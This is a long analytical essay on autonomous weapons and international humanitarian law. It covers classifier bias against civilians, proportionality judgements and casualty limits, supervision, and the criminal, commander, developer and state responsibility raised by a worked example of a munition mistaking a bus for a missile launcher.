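Soldiers misidentify people too, often because they are afraid or exhausted. A machine has no life to protect, so its designers can make it wait for better evidence when a soldier would shoot first. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for reasons like these that machines might eventually respect distinction better than people do. If he is right, a ban on autonomous weapons could lead to more civilian deaths.

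Some evidence supports this. On the Vincennes, frightened sailors reported that an airliner was descending while their equipment showed it climbing. In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, a face-matching aid was more accurate than the people it advised. But measuring altitude and comparing faces are much narrower tasks than deciding whether someone is surrendering, and the Patriot batteries in 2003 misclassified friendly aircraft. There seems to be no published trial in which soldiers and an autonomous weapon judged the same battlefield scenes with the same information. Such a trial would have to count both the civilians each attacked and the enemies each missed.

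The argument from fear supports remotely piloted drones as well as autonomous weapons, because a drone's operator is also out of the line of fire and can wait for better evidence. An autonomous weapon has an advantage over a remotely piloted one only where it identifies targets more accurately or where a person could not respond in time.

Even a successful trial might not settle the legal question. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish two ways of reading IHL. If the law regulates only effects, armed forces may use any mix of people and machines that keeps those effects lawful, and a more accurate machine is a strong candidate. If the law also requires people to make certain judgements, accuracy alone is not enough. Under either reading, the average error rate does not show who suffers the errors.

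### Who bears the errors

In the worked example, the munition flagged 20 of 980 civilian vehicles. Suppose 50 of these vehicles are trucks piled with the belongings of displaced families, and the munition flags 16 of them but only four of the other 930. The overall rate of false flags is still 2 per cent, but a family in a loaded truck faces a 32 per cent chance of being flagged, about 75 times the risk to people in the other vehicles. If testers photographed traffic before the war, their test images might not have included any such trucks.

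*Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) describes two ways such patterns can harm civilians. A system may mistake civilians for threats. For example, designers might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status although migrant workers commonly use them, or treat a group of men with rifles as fighters where people carry rifles to hunt or celebrate. A system may also fail to detect civilians. Software that checks an area for civilians might miss wheelchair users if its training data included few of them, and the attacker would then underestimate the danger to people nearby.

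These examples are hypothetical. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, the report behind the article, draws on an expert workshop, and armed forces seem to have published no error rates for different groups of civilians. There is firmer evidence of such patterns in civilian software. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face-analysis programs misjudged the sex of up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but of no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Those figures don't measure the error in a weapon, but they are a good reason to test weapons for similar differences between groups.

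People have biases too, and can pass them on to machines. SIPRI (2024) gives the example of assuming that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets. If analysts label training data on that assumption, a classifier can match the labels perfectly and still repeat the analysts' mistake. Software can also spread an error further than one prejudiced soldier could, because every copy of a version has the same weakness. But engineers can measure that weakness and correct every copy, which is much harder to do with an army's habits.

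More representative data would help, but Bruun and Bo note that collecting it may mean closer surveillance of the local population. They recommend limiting autonomous weapons to situations that do not depend on judging human activity or characteristics, such as attacks on clearly identifiable military objects in areas without civilians. An operator who knows about the loaded trucks can at least keep the munition away from roads that displaced families use, but one who knows only the overall figure of 2 per cent would have no reason to do so.

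## What must a commander understand to judge proportionality?

A weapon that identifies every tank correctly can still kill civilians living next to one. To apply the proportionality rule, a commander has to forecast the civilian harm and the military advantage, then weigh one against the other. Software can help a great deal with forecasting the harm but much less with the advantage. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether software should have any part in the weighing.

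### The reasonably well-informed person

*Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), a trial judgment of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), provides a standard for judging proportionality decisions. Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo for almost two years of the siege. The judges asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making sensible use of the available facts, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

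As with mistakes about a target, the law excuses honest errors but not avoidable ignorance. A commander who received a report of a crowded shelter and never opened it could not rely on his sincere belief that the area was empty. The judges added that an attacker must still follow the rule when the enemy fails to move civilians away from its troops.

### Estimating the harm

Zając (2023), a philosopher, divides the judgement into three tasks that different people can perform: estimating collateral harm, assessing military advantage and deciding whether the harm is excessive. He describes the first as essentially physics, and armed forces already use software for it. In simplified form, the software predicts how far blast and fragments will reach and combines this with the number of people in each place:

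$$H = \sum_j p_j n_j$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of people expected in place $j$, and $p_j$ is each person's chance of dying in the strike. If six people in a neighbouring house each have a 30 per cent chance of dying, and two people on the road each have a 10 per cent chance, the estimate is two deaths.

The estimate leaves out any harm that nobody has entered. Zając gives the example of a strike on a bridge that also damages a power plant. People die later because they cannot charge their phones to call an ambulance. He thinks the estimate should include these deaths, although some lawyers disagree. Staff can list fixed sites such as power plants and hospitals beforehand, but people move around, which makes $n_j$ harder to know than $p_j$. Engineers can measure a warhead's blast on a test range, but they cannot measure in advance how many people will be in a particular house at the time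 of a strike.

### Who should do the weighing?

Military advantage depends on the commander's plan. In another of Zając's examples, destroying one tank may achieve little unless it is blocking the road for a major offensive. A crew looking at the tank may not know about the offensive.

Deciding what is excessive is harder still, because lives and military gains have no common unit. Zając discusses an American captain who, under fire and with two wounded men, fired missiles at a building he knew contained a mother and child. Informed people disagree about whether that was acceptable. One lawyer has proposed a grid that rates harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial, but people then disagree about what counts as moderate.

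Zając concludes that no AI below human-level understanding could judge proportionality. He proposes that a commander make the judgement in advance and give the weapon a limit, for instance to strike a particular command post unless the strike would kill more than three civilians. The weapon would only estimate the number of civilian deaths and compare it with the limit. For long conventional wars, he would extend this to a "price tag" for each type of equipment, a maximum number of civilian deaths that would be higher for a tank than for a truck.

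One advantage of software is that it has no personal stake in carrying out the strike. Zając points out that a pilot may skew an estimate so the mission can go ahead, and that commanders tend to overrate the benefits of their own plans. A senior officer who knows the target's value can set the limit on civilian harm without the pressure of combat. Salmanowitz suggests that explanations could help commanders check such a system, for example if a weapon reported that it had held fire because too many civilians were nearby. Such a report would show that the weapon applied the limit, but not that it counted the civilians correctly.

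The main objection is that the limit can become outdated. If the offensive takes a different road, destroying the tank no longer justifies three deaths. Zając replies that a pilot out of radio contact would also act on old orders. This is a fair answer for a single planned strike, but a weaker one for a fixed limit that would apply to every tank whatever the situation. A limit of two deaths per tank would also allow 20 munitions to kill 40 civilians, even if no commander had judged 40 deaths acceptable for the whole operation.

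Commanders may also come to treat a casualty limit as permission to cause harm up to that limit. US forces formerly required a more senior commander to approve any strike whose expected civilian casualties exceeded a set cut-off. The cut-off determined who had to approve a strike, not whether it was lawful, but an officer could easily treat any strike below it as already justified.

States are divided here too between the two readings of IHL that Boulanin and colleagues distinguish, one concerned only with effects and the other also requiring human judgement. An objection based on the limits of machines may not last, since AI systems have become far more capable since Zając wrote. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) avoid this problem by arguing against autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules better than people do. The proportionality rule supports their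 argument because it sets only an upper limit on civilian harm. An officer may decide against a lawful strike, but a weapon with a limit of three civilian deaths will go ahead if it expects two.

### Deaths missing from the estimate

A tool's opacity matters even when people make every proportionality judgment, because they can weigh only the information they have. Suppose a commander uses a decision-support tool to identify empty buildings. One in 20 of the buildings it classifies as empty is occupied, by an average of 10 people, and a strike kills everyone inside. The expected toll is then 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 deaths per strike, or 100 deaths over 200 strikes. A commander who does not know the error rate leaves these deaths out of the proportionality judgment.

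An average of half a death per strike would probably not make an attack on an enemy headquarters excessive, but it might make an attack on a few stored rifles excessive. The treaty does not say whether harm that "may be expected" means the most likely outcome or an average weighted by probability. If it means the most likely outcome, each strike is expected to kill nobody, although 200 such strikes will kill about 100 people. The weighted reading is more sensible, because otherwise a commander could ignore a 40 per cent chance of killing a family.

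The commander also needs to know what the error rate measures. A supplier might say that the tool misses 5 per cent of occupied buildings, which sounds like the same figure. But a tool with that miss rate is most dangerous where few people have fled, because more of the buildings it reports as empty will be occupied. Suppose it never mistakes an empty building for an occupied one. If 10 per cent of a district's buildings are occupied, about 0.6 per cent of those it reports as empty will have people inside. If 90 per cent are occupied, the figure is 31 per cent, and each strike carries about three expected deaths.

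Knowing why the tool fails can be more useful than knowing how often. If it infers occupancy partly from mobile-phone signals, it may report full shelters as empty during a long power cut, when phones have run out of charge. A commander who knew this would stop relying on the tool until the power returned, or send a drone to look, rather than keep adding the average error of half a death to the estimate for each strike.

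### When is ignorance reasonable?

Under the *Galić* standard, a commander's ignorance of the error rate is hard to defend if the rate is in a test report the commander could have read, or if nobody tested the tool and the commander never asked. But if careful tests found one error in 1,000 and the rate rose to one in 20 only because the war changed how people lived, the commander's first estimates may have been reasonable.

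They do not remain reasonable indefinitely. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, imagines drones that mistake civilians for targets when a traditional clothing pattern appears at a certain angle. Careful testing missed the fault, so the first deaths are accidents. But over a month several platoons have similar incidents, and each treats its own as an isolated malfunction. Kwik argues that once a force has information revealing such a risk, the duty to take precautions requires it to act.

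The occupancy tool shows why units need to share reports. Suppose ten units each carry out 20 strikes on buildings the tool reports as empty. Each unit has about a 74 per cent chance of hitting at most one occupied building, which it could easily dismiss as bad luck. Together, the units would hit about ten occupied buildings in 200 strikes, enough to show that a reported rate of one in 1,000 was badly wrong. Sharing reports helps only if somebody finds out who was inside. Kwik cites research showing that US assessments after strikes are often incomplete and mostly concern whether the target needs to be hit again.

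Kwik presents his full system of monitoring and review as best practice, not as existing law. He also suggests that without such monitoring, a commander's failure to act cannot be called unreasonable, because the risk was not yet foreseeable. Taken literally, this would let a force avoid blame by not monitoring. The *Galić* standard partly guards against this, since a commander who never asks what earlier strikes hit is hardly well informed. Whether such ignorance also amounts to criminal fault is a separate question.

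Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) takes the stricter view that fielding a system without sufficiently understanding its behaviour makes compliance with IHL impossible. This is persuasive for an untested system. It would be too strict if "sufficient" meant knowing every possible failure, because commanders do not know this about any complex equipment.

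### An assessment made hours before the strike

Even a good estimate of civilian harm may be out of date by the time an autonomous weapon strikes. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), by the law professor Charles Trumbull, describes a weapon that searches for tanks for 24 hours over 100 square miles. The commander who activates it does not know whether it will hit a tank in an empty field or the same tank driving through a town.

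The ICRC's test requires every possible strike to be lawful despite any reasonably foreseeable change after activation, which is stricter than judging the average outcome. Suppose a tank is parked beside a market square that is deserted except between 7 a.m. and 1 p.m., when a strike would kill eight people. A munition launched at 2 a.m. is equally likely to find the tank at any time in the next 24 hours, so it has a one in four chance of striking during the market, and the expected harm is two deaths. If destroying the tank would justify two deaths but not eight, a commander who weighed the average would launch, but the ICRC's test would forbid it. Limiting the search to four hours would make the launch acceptable under either standard, because it would end before the market opens.

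A limit on area works similarly, by keeping the weapon in places the commander has information about. Restricting the type of target makes the military advantage easier to predict, since the value of destroying a tank usually changes less from hour to hour than the value of destroying a truck. A cap on the number of engagements limits the total harm and makes the commander reconsider whether another strike is worthwhile. Destroying a tenth tank may bring little advantage if the enemy began retreating after the fifth.

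These limits have to work together. If a weapon sometimes mistakes school buses for armoured vehicles, Trumbull suggests using it only at night, when the buses are empty, and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools. But more people are at home at night, so a night strike on a correctly identified vehicle in a residential street could kill more people than one at midday. He also proposes a smaller warhead for built-up areas, which would reduce this danger.

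According to the ICRC, armed forces already use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent, keep many of them fixed in place, and supervise almost all of them in real time. Proportionality is rarely difficult to judge when a ship's gun fires at missiles over open sea. It becomes harder to judge as forces use mobile munitions over land for longer periods. Boulanin and colleagues found that states had given little detail on how long before a strike a proportionality assessment can be made and still be valid. The general view was that the assessment should be made closer to the strike when the surroundings are changeable or civilians are likely to be present.

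### Calling off an attack

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack arises only when excessive harm "becomes apparent", which cannot happen if nobody is watching. Boulanin and colleagues report that some states and experts therefore infer a duty to supervise the weapon and keep the ability to stop it. Others reply that the law requires only feasible precautions, and that supervision may not be feasible when the enemy is jamming communications.

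Neither position fits every attack. If the limits on time and area reliably keep the weapon away from civilians, supervision adds little. If the assessment depends on a road staying empty and the commander has no good reason to expect it to, somebody needs to watch the road. Where jamming makes that impossible, the commander should tighten the limits or use another weapon. A commander who turns off a working link for convenience cannot plausibly call supervision infeasible. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets cannot use the lack of time as an excuse.

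Supervision also has to give people a real chance to intervene. Suppose one operator watches 12 munitions in turn for ten seconds each. The operator sees each one only every two minutes, so most 20-second dives will begin and end unseen. The operator also needs a view of the surroundings, because a close-up of a targeted tank may not show a family approaching it.

A supervisor watching the video may still not know how important the target is. Zając quotes a legal scholar who thinks low-level personnel should therefore halt an attack on their own only when the harm would be extreme. Read broadly, this view would leave little of the duty to cancel an attack. Commanders can reduce the problem by telling the supervisor beforehand how much harm would be too much. Zając suggests that when the link is too weak to carry video, the weapon should send its harm estimate to the commander, who then decides.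 The commander would still depend on the estimate being right.

### Can the law require a more accurate but opaque system?

Too little trust can also kill civilians. Suppose a newer occupancy tool wrongly reports a building as empty only once in 100 cases, but nobody can explain how it works. Using it would cut the expected deaths over 200 strikes from 100 to 20. Commanders have a duty to choose the means that minimise civilian harm, and that duty has no exception for systems that are hard to explain. A commander who has both tools and keeps using the old one out of a general dislike of black boxes may be breaking the law.

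Boulanin and colleagues describe a position close to this, citing papers by Australia, Britain and Germany among others. On this view, people alone are responsible for complying with the law, but they may, "and perhaps ought to", rely on technical systems when doing so is more likely to reduce unlawful harm. The Israeli personnel who tested a replica targeting system were especially averse to its recommendations when the expected collateral damage was high. If such a system estimated harm more accurately than people, their caution could lead to more deaths.

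The best argument against such a duty is that the lower error rate may not hold outside the test conditions. Suppose the new tool is wrong once in 100 reports under familiar conditions but once in five during a power cut, while the old one is wrong once in 20 under both. The new tool will cause more deaths than the old one if more than about 21 per cent of strikes take place during power cuts. A commander who does not know that power cuts matter cannot tell which tool is safer. Being able to explain the tool therefore has practical value, but does not always outweigh a large difference in accuracy.

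A more accurate tool may also lead a force to attack more often. If faster analysis increased the number of strikes from 200 to 1,200, the new tool's errors would cause 120 expected deaths, more than the old tool's 100. A lower error rate is therefore not enough to conclude that civilians are safer, although the old tool would still not be a better precaution for any single strike.

The duty to minimise harm applies to the means an attacker can feasibly use, so it does not clearly oblige a state to buy the best system on the market. It also cannot oblige anyone to use an unlawful weapon. The ICRC argues that a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature if it is too opaque for users to understand, predict or explain its output. That objection is weaker for a tool that only estimates how many people are in a building, because people still choose the target and can check the estimate.

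The argument for a duty to use the more accurate tool is strongest when the commander already has it and testers have tried it in similar conditions. A commander who still rejects it should have a specific reason to doubt the test results, such as a power cut. The commander can also use the old and new tools together. If the commander strikes only when both classify a building as empty, the expected deaths cannot be higher than with either tool alone, though the force will give up some strikes on buildings that were empty.

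## Who can be held to account when an attack goes wrong?

Suppose an autonomous munition searching a road for missile launchers destroys a bus and kills 23 civilians. The operator had launched it on a commander's orders and was watching its video. When the munition selected the bus, the screen showed a small picture, the label "launcher" and a confidence of 91 per cent. The operator had 15 seconds to call off the attack but did not do so.

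The commander had received a report of a test in which 40 buses had luggage piled on the roof and the classifier mistook 6 of them for launchers. An engineer at the manufacturer had earlier lowered the score needed for an attack from 95 to 90 per cent, so that the munition would overlook fewer launchers.

Each of these people contributed to the deaths, but a criminal court would ask what each knew and intended. It might convict none of them, and the state could still owe compensation.

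### The operator

A prosecutor at the International Criminal Court (ICC) would probably charge the operator with intentionally directing an attack against civilians, under Article 8 of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty. The prosecutor would have to prove that the operator directed an attack, that its object was civilians, and that the operator intended this. Article 30 generally requires "intent and knowledge". People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". They know a circumstance, such as the passengers' civilian status, only if they are aware of it.

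An operator who believed the label had no such awareness. In *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, Coco (2023) considers a drone that mistakes a civilian car for a military vehicle, and concludes that this charge would probably fail because the operator did not notice the error.

Lawyers disagree about whether an operator who had doubts but let the attack continue is criminally responsible. Common-law systems call this conduct recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Many civil-law systems have a similar concept, *dolus eventualis*, in which the person foresees the harm and accepts it. In 2009, ICC judges in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, held that Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires something close to certainty. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility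 in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, report that many scholars also think Article 30 excludes recklessness, but that the meaning of "intentionally" in Article 8 remains in dispute. Additional Protocol I instead uses "wilfully", which the ICRC, in its commentary, and the Yugoslavia tribunal interpret as including recklessness.

The table shows which states of mind would satisfy each standard.

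| What the operator thought | Rome Statute, strict reading | Protocol I, as the tribunal read it | A national negligence offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Those are passengers" | Yes | Yes | Yes, though a graver charge is likely |
| "It may be a bus, but I'll let it run" | No | Yes, if the risk was unjustified | Yes, if the risk was unjustified |
| No doubt, though a careful operator would have noticed the windows | No | No | Yes |
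| No doubt, and the picture was too blurred to raise any | No | No | No |

The prosecutor also has to identify a criminal act. The bus was not yet in view when the operator launched the munition, and once the bus appeared, the operator only failed to intervene. According to Bo and colleagues, the states negotiating the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions, and it is still unsettled whether failing to stop an attack counts as committing it. Even an operator who recognised the passengers might therefore have a defence. Requiring the operator to approve each strike would largely remove this problem, because giving approval is an act.

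The charge would change if the munition had hit a real launcher and killed the passengers of a bus beside it. The prosecutor would then have to prove that the operator knew the civilian harm would be "clearly excessive". Coco points to a footnote in the court's official list of the elements of crimes that requires the accused to have actually made that value judgement. An operator who left the judgement to the software would not meet this requirement.

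Bo and colleagues suggest that a system's opacity could make it hard to prove that an attack caused deaths. Protocol I, unlike the Rome Statute, requires that proof for this crime. In the bus case, investigators could establish from the wreckage that the attack killed the passengers. Opacity is a bigger obstacle to proving what the operator knew. If nobody could say when the classifier was likely to fail, the operator had no specific reason to doubt it, but an operator who saw passengers could not rely on this argument.

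### When deferring to the machine is a fault

Automation bias may explain why the operator overlooked a row of windows on the screen, but it is not a defence in itself. The closest defence is a mistake of fact. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, such a mistake excludes guilt if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. Coco explains that the mistake must be honest but need not be reasonable. Judges may still treat a very unreasonable belief as evidence that the accused is lying.

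An operator affected by automation bias will usually lack intent, and may not have been reckless either, because the bias can prevent people from noticing the risk. Negligence covers people who failed to notice a risk they should have noticed, but neither Protocol I nor the Rome Statute makes negligent attacks a war crime. Some national laws do punish them, and armed forces can impose discipline.

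Suppose the operator had attended a course on automation bias. Under Article 30, a general warning that the machine can err does not amount to knowing that this vehicle is a bus. It is also weak evidence of recklessness, because everyone who uses a weapon knows that it can fail. A drill in spotting loaded buses a week earlier would be better evidence, because judges might then doubt that the operator never considered that the vehicle could be one. But Coco cites experiments in which pilots over-trusted automated systems even after learning that the systems were fallible, so a warned operator can still make an honest mistake.

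Training matters most under a negligence standard, because the court would compare the operator with a reasonable person who had the same training. Investigators could test how such a person would have acted by replaying the recorded 15 seconds to 50 similar operators, mixed in with ordinary attacks. The case against the operator would be strong if 45 of them stopped the attack, but if 40 let it run, the screen or the training would be a likelier explanation than one person's carelessness. A replay cannot reproduce the fear of combat, so it would probably make the mistake look easier to avoid than it was.

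Coco suggests that lawmakers consider a negligence offence, or even one that requires no guilty mind, with lighter sentences than for intentional crimes. He cites early experiments in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias, though he notes that the finding is contested. The threat of punishment might make operators examine images more carefully, but it cannot help them recognise a bus when the image is too blurred to show one.

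Some operators deliberately avoid knowledge, for example by switching off a video feed they suspect will show civilians. The legal scholar Tim McFarland proposes treating such "wilful blindness" as knowledge. According to Coco, no ICC judgment has adopted this reading, and the prosecutor might still be unable to prove an intent to attack civilians.

### The commander

The commander chose the road, the time and the weapon, and had the test report. The prosecution could therefore charge the commander with directing the attack, and traffic could decide the case. The tests suggest that the classifier flags 15 per cent of loaded buses. If 30 such buses used the road during the search, and each had an independent 15 per cent chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one false flag would be

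$$1 - 0.85^{30} \approx 0.99$$

With only one bus, the chance of the munition selecting a bus would be 15 per cent. A commander who knew the test result and expected 30 buses would be close to certain that the munition would select one unless it found a launcher first. A commander who gave the same order expecting one bus looks at worst reckless. Bo and colleagues treat practical certainty as sufficient for intent. Coco notes that the German criminal lawyer Kai Ambos would require an aim to harm civilians, which would protect even the commander who expected 30 buses.

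The legal review can help prove what the commander knew. If the reviewers had forbidden use on bus routes and the manual included that limit, ignoring it would be evidence of knowledge or intent. A commander who never opened the report may have violated the duty to take precautions, but that violation is not in itself a war crime under either treaty.

Commanders can also be guilty because of what their subordinates do. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than the one in Article 30. The Yugoslavia tribunal set a higher standard than "should have known" by requiring that the commander had information that put them on notice. Reports of earlier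 strikes on buses could meet that requirement.

This lower standard is of limited use because it applies only if someone under the commander committed a crime. The munition cannot commit a crime, and an operator who made an honest mistake has not committed one. Coco describes a minority view, held by the lawyers Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias but not adopted by courts, that an unlawful result should be enough even if no subordinate had a guilty mind. On this view, a commander who failed to install an available update that fixed the bus fault could be negligent.

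West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, is more confident about existing law. She asks whether the commander reasonably understood how the weapon worked, authorised it consistently with its intended use and IHL, and met a commander's duties if something went wrong. She writes that if any answer is no and a war crime follows, the commander will be directly or indirectly liable. These are good questions, but her conclusion assumes that there was a war crime, which is the hardest thing to prove in the bus case. Even without that proof, a commander who failed her test might still face discipline or a charge of neglecting a military duty.

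### The developer

Prosecutors would probably accuse the engineer of aiding and abetting a war crime. The Rome Statute requires that the help be given "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, but this engineer wanted the munition to find more launchers. Customary law generally requires knowledge instead of purpose, but the engineer would still have to have known that the work would assist a crime, and the work must have had a substantial effect on that crime. The charge would fail if neither the operator nor the commander committed a crime, because there would be no crime to aid.

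Timing is a further obstacle, because a war crime must be linked to an armed conflict and the engineer may have changed the setting years before the war began. Bo and colleagues think the link would be easier to prove if developers updated the software during the fighting or took part in setting targets. A developer who adjusted the classifier after hearing that the army was using it to target buses would be in serious legal danger.

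Investigators can trace the developer's part in this strike from the logged score alone, even though the model is opaque and many engineers, data labellers and suppliers contributed to it. The score was 91, so the munition would have spared the bus under the old setting of 95 but attacked it under the new one of 90. The engineer's change was therefore a cause of the deaths, although this does not make the engineer guilty. If the error had come from the training images instead, finding the responsible person would be far harder.

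Victims could sue the company, but courts may protect military suppliers. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the makers of the Aegis system. A US appeals court rejected their claims, holding that suppliers owed no duty of care to people whom US forces had treated as enemies in combat, even by mistake.

### The state

A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of the operator and the commander is easy to attribute, because states answer for their armed forces even when soldiers disobey orders. A private engineer's conduct is attributable only if the state directed or controlled it, or later adopted it as its own. But if the state was bound to conduct a legal review of the munition and bought it without a proper one, it would be responsible for that failure.

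A claimant does not generally have to prove that any individual was guilty, or even identify who made the error. In July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. The court thought those who fired the missile had most likely mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, and it did not need to decide who they were. The weapon was not autonomous, but the same reasoning would suit a strike involving many people.

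Proving a breach is harder, because the obligation may require some fault. Bo and colleagues report that some lawyers think the rule against making civilians "the object of attack" covers only deliberate attacks. On that reading, a mistaken strike on the bus would not violate the rule. The claimant could argue instead that the state failed to take precautions, since its commander had the test report and sent the munition down a bus route anyway. The munition's opacity does little to weaken this claim, because the claim depends on the report and the order.

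States disagree about failures that nobody could have foreseen. The United States has argued that unintended harm from an equipment malfunction does not in itself violate IHL. Switzerland holds that a state remains responsible for unlawful acts and the resulting harm, even when a malfunction causes them. West distinguishes malfunctions, which she limits to unforeseeable hardware failures, from software errors. She argues that states must accept the risk of errors if they want the benefits of autonomous weapons. That is reasonable, but attributing an error to a state does not show that the state broke a rule. Her distinction also fits the bus case poorly, because testers had already found the error and measured its rate.

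A state responsible for a violation must stop it and make full reparation. Another state usually has to bring the claim, but the passengers' government may be too weak to do so, or may have fired the weapon itself. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states be liable for serious violations involving autonomous weapons without proof of fault. Her proposal would help the families more than a new criminal offence would, but states have not adopted it.

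### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Philosophers noticed this problem before lawyers did. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour. When a machine learns its own rules, its makers and operators lose some of that ability. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what the machines do.

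Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He holds that we can fight justly only if we can justly hold someone responsible for each death. For a highly autonomous weapon, the candidates are the programmer, the commander and the machine. The programmer cannot foresee the weapon's choices, the commander does not control them, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

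Neither argument fits the bus very well, because the error was in a test report. The gap would be real if careful testing had found nothing. West replies that civilian deaths do not always involve a crime, whatever the weapon, and that we should ask whether AI reduces our existing ability to hold people liable. This is the right comparison for criminal law, since gunners also kill people through blameless accidents. It is less reassuring about a series of small faults. The engineer lowered a threshold, the commander skimmed a report and the operator missed some windows. Each could have been more careful, but perhaps none was careless enough to be convicted. State responsibility can cover such a series because it does not require one person to have committed the whole wrong. Sparrow could still object that no person answers for the deaths when a treasury pays.

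The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for an accident, protecting the reputation of a technical system they had little control over. The bus operator is an obvious candidate because they were the last person who could have stopped the attack. The reprimand that an Army board recommended for the Patriot tactical director in 2003 also fits her description, if Hawley is right that it was unjustified.

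Both problems can arise from the same strike. A court may find that nobody's conduct meets the standard for a crime, while the armed force dismisses the operator and keeps using the same screen. Adding a human supervisor solves neither problem if that person has too little time or information to change the outcome.

Wood instead compares people who use opaque weapons to handlers of military dogs. A handler cannot see into a dog's mind but knows how it behaves and decides when to release it, so the handler answers for what it does. Likewise, he argues, the handler of an AI weapon can answer for it without understanding its calculations. Wood would have handlers take part in the system's training, try to trick it, learn when it fails, and refuse to use it where the risk to civilians is too high. They would also help investigate its mistakes and have a say in its retraining.

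Assigning a handler makes one person responsible before anything goes wrong, which is better than looking for a culprit afterwards. It is fair only if the handler has the knowledge and authority that Wood describes. Someone who helped to train the bus classifier would probably know about loaded roofs and could have refused the mission. An operator who received the munition last week and had 15 seconds to act would be a handler only in name, and would likely become a moral crumple zone. Even a good handler may miss a rare fault or one introduced by a recent update. The dog comparison also supports compensation better than punishment, because many legal systems make an animal's keeper pay for the harm it does without treating the keeper as a criminal.

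### What investigators need

After a strike, traceability usually matters more than explainability. To answer most questions of responsibility, investigators need to reconstruct what the software and the people did, but they don't need to explain why the classifier, for example, misidentified a bus as a launcher.

| Question about the bus | What investigators need | Must they explain the model? |
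|---|---|---|
| Had reviewers approved this software? | Model version and review file | No |
| Would the old setting have spared the bus? | Logged score and both settings | No |
| What could the operator see, and for how long? | Timed recording of the screen, including label and confidence | No |
| Did anybody try to stop the attack? | Operator's actions and log of the data link | No |
| Did the commander exceed the tested limits? | Orders, location, traffic estimates and test report | No |
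| Why did the classifier mistake the bus for a launcher? | Sensor data and a working copy of the model | Yes |
| What did the operator believe? | Testimony, messages and training record | No, and no log can settle it |

The fifth answer may be the most important for the commander, and it comes mostly from ordinary paperwork. A force that loses the traffic estimate will know little about the decision to use the weapon, even if it logged every calculation the weapon's software made.

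Investigators also need both the original sensor data and the picture as it appeared on the operator's screen. The camera may have stored a sharp image while the data link delivered a blurred one. Judges who saw only the sharp image might blame the operator for missing windows that were never visible on the screen. If the force keeps only the compressed video, judges might instead excuse an operator who missed something that was visible.

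Engineers could rerun the model to look for the cause of the error, unless an update had overwritten it or it had kept learning after the strike. Their explanation would help most in preventing another strike and in deciding whether the developer should have found the fault. It would add little to the case against an operator who had recognised the passengers.

Coco mentions a proposal to make operators explain fully why they approved a machine's choice or did not veto it. This could work for an analyst with an hour to study a target, but not for someone with 15 seconds. An explanation written after the deaths would also be weaker evidence than a recording, because the writer would know the outcome. For a fast weapon, the armed forces should record the commander's reasons before launch.

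### Secret evidence

A state has good reasons to keep a weapon's weak points secret, but the force that fired the weapon usually holds the logs and may have an interest in what they show. Storing a sealed copy of the logs with an office outside the chain of command would make later changes easier to detect without making the logs public.

West discusses a US-led declaration on military AI that 54 states had endorsed by September 2024. Under the declaration, states should make the documentation of military AI auditable by their "relevant defense personnel". That would help internal investigators, but the declaration makes no provision for courts or the families of the dead.

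Secrecy can also harm the accused. If the test report is classified, the operator may be unable to show that the commander knew about the fault and never passed on the warning. Some national courts examine such reports by using judges and lawyers with security clearance, closed hearings or written summaries, though a summary is of little use if it omits the number of buses in the test.

International courts have less power to obtain such records. Article 72 of the Rome Statute lets a state object to disclosures that would harm its national security, and sets out steps for seeking a compromise. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), Britain cited secrecy in refusing to give the International Court of Justice certain naval orders, and the judges drew no conclusion against it from the refusal. If a court followed that approach for the bus, the state could keep its log secret with little consequence.

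### Have investigations produced accountability?

States must investigate suspected war crimes, and failing to do so is itself a violation, but they have wide discretion over how they investigate. Bo and colleagues describe routine assessments after strikes, safety investigations of technical faults, administrative inquiries into the facts, and criminal investigations. States rarely publish details of how these work. A safety investigation of the bus strike might lead to a better classifier within weeks without naming anyone at fault, while a criminal investigation could last years and change nothing about the weapon.

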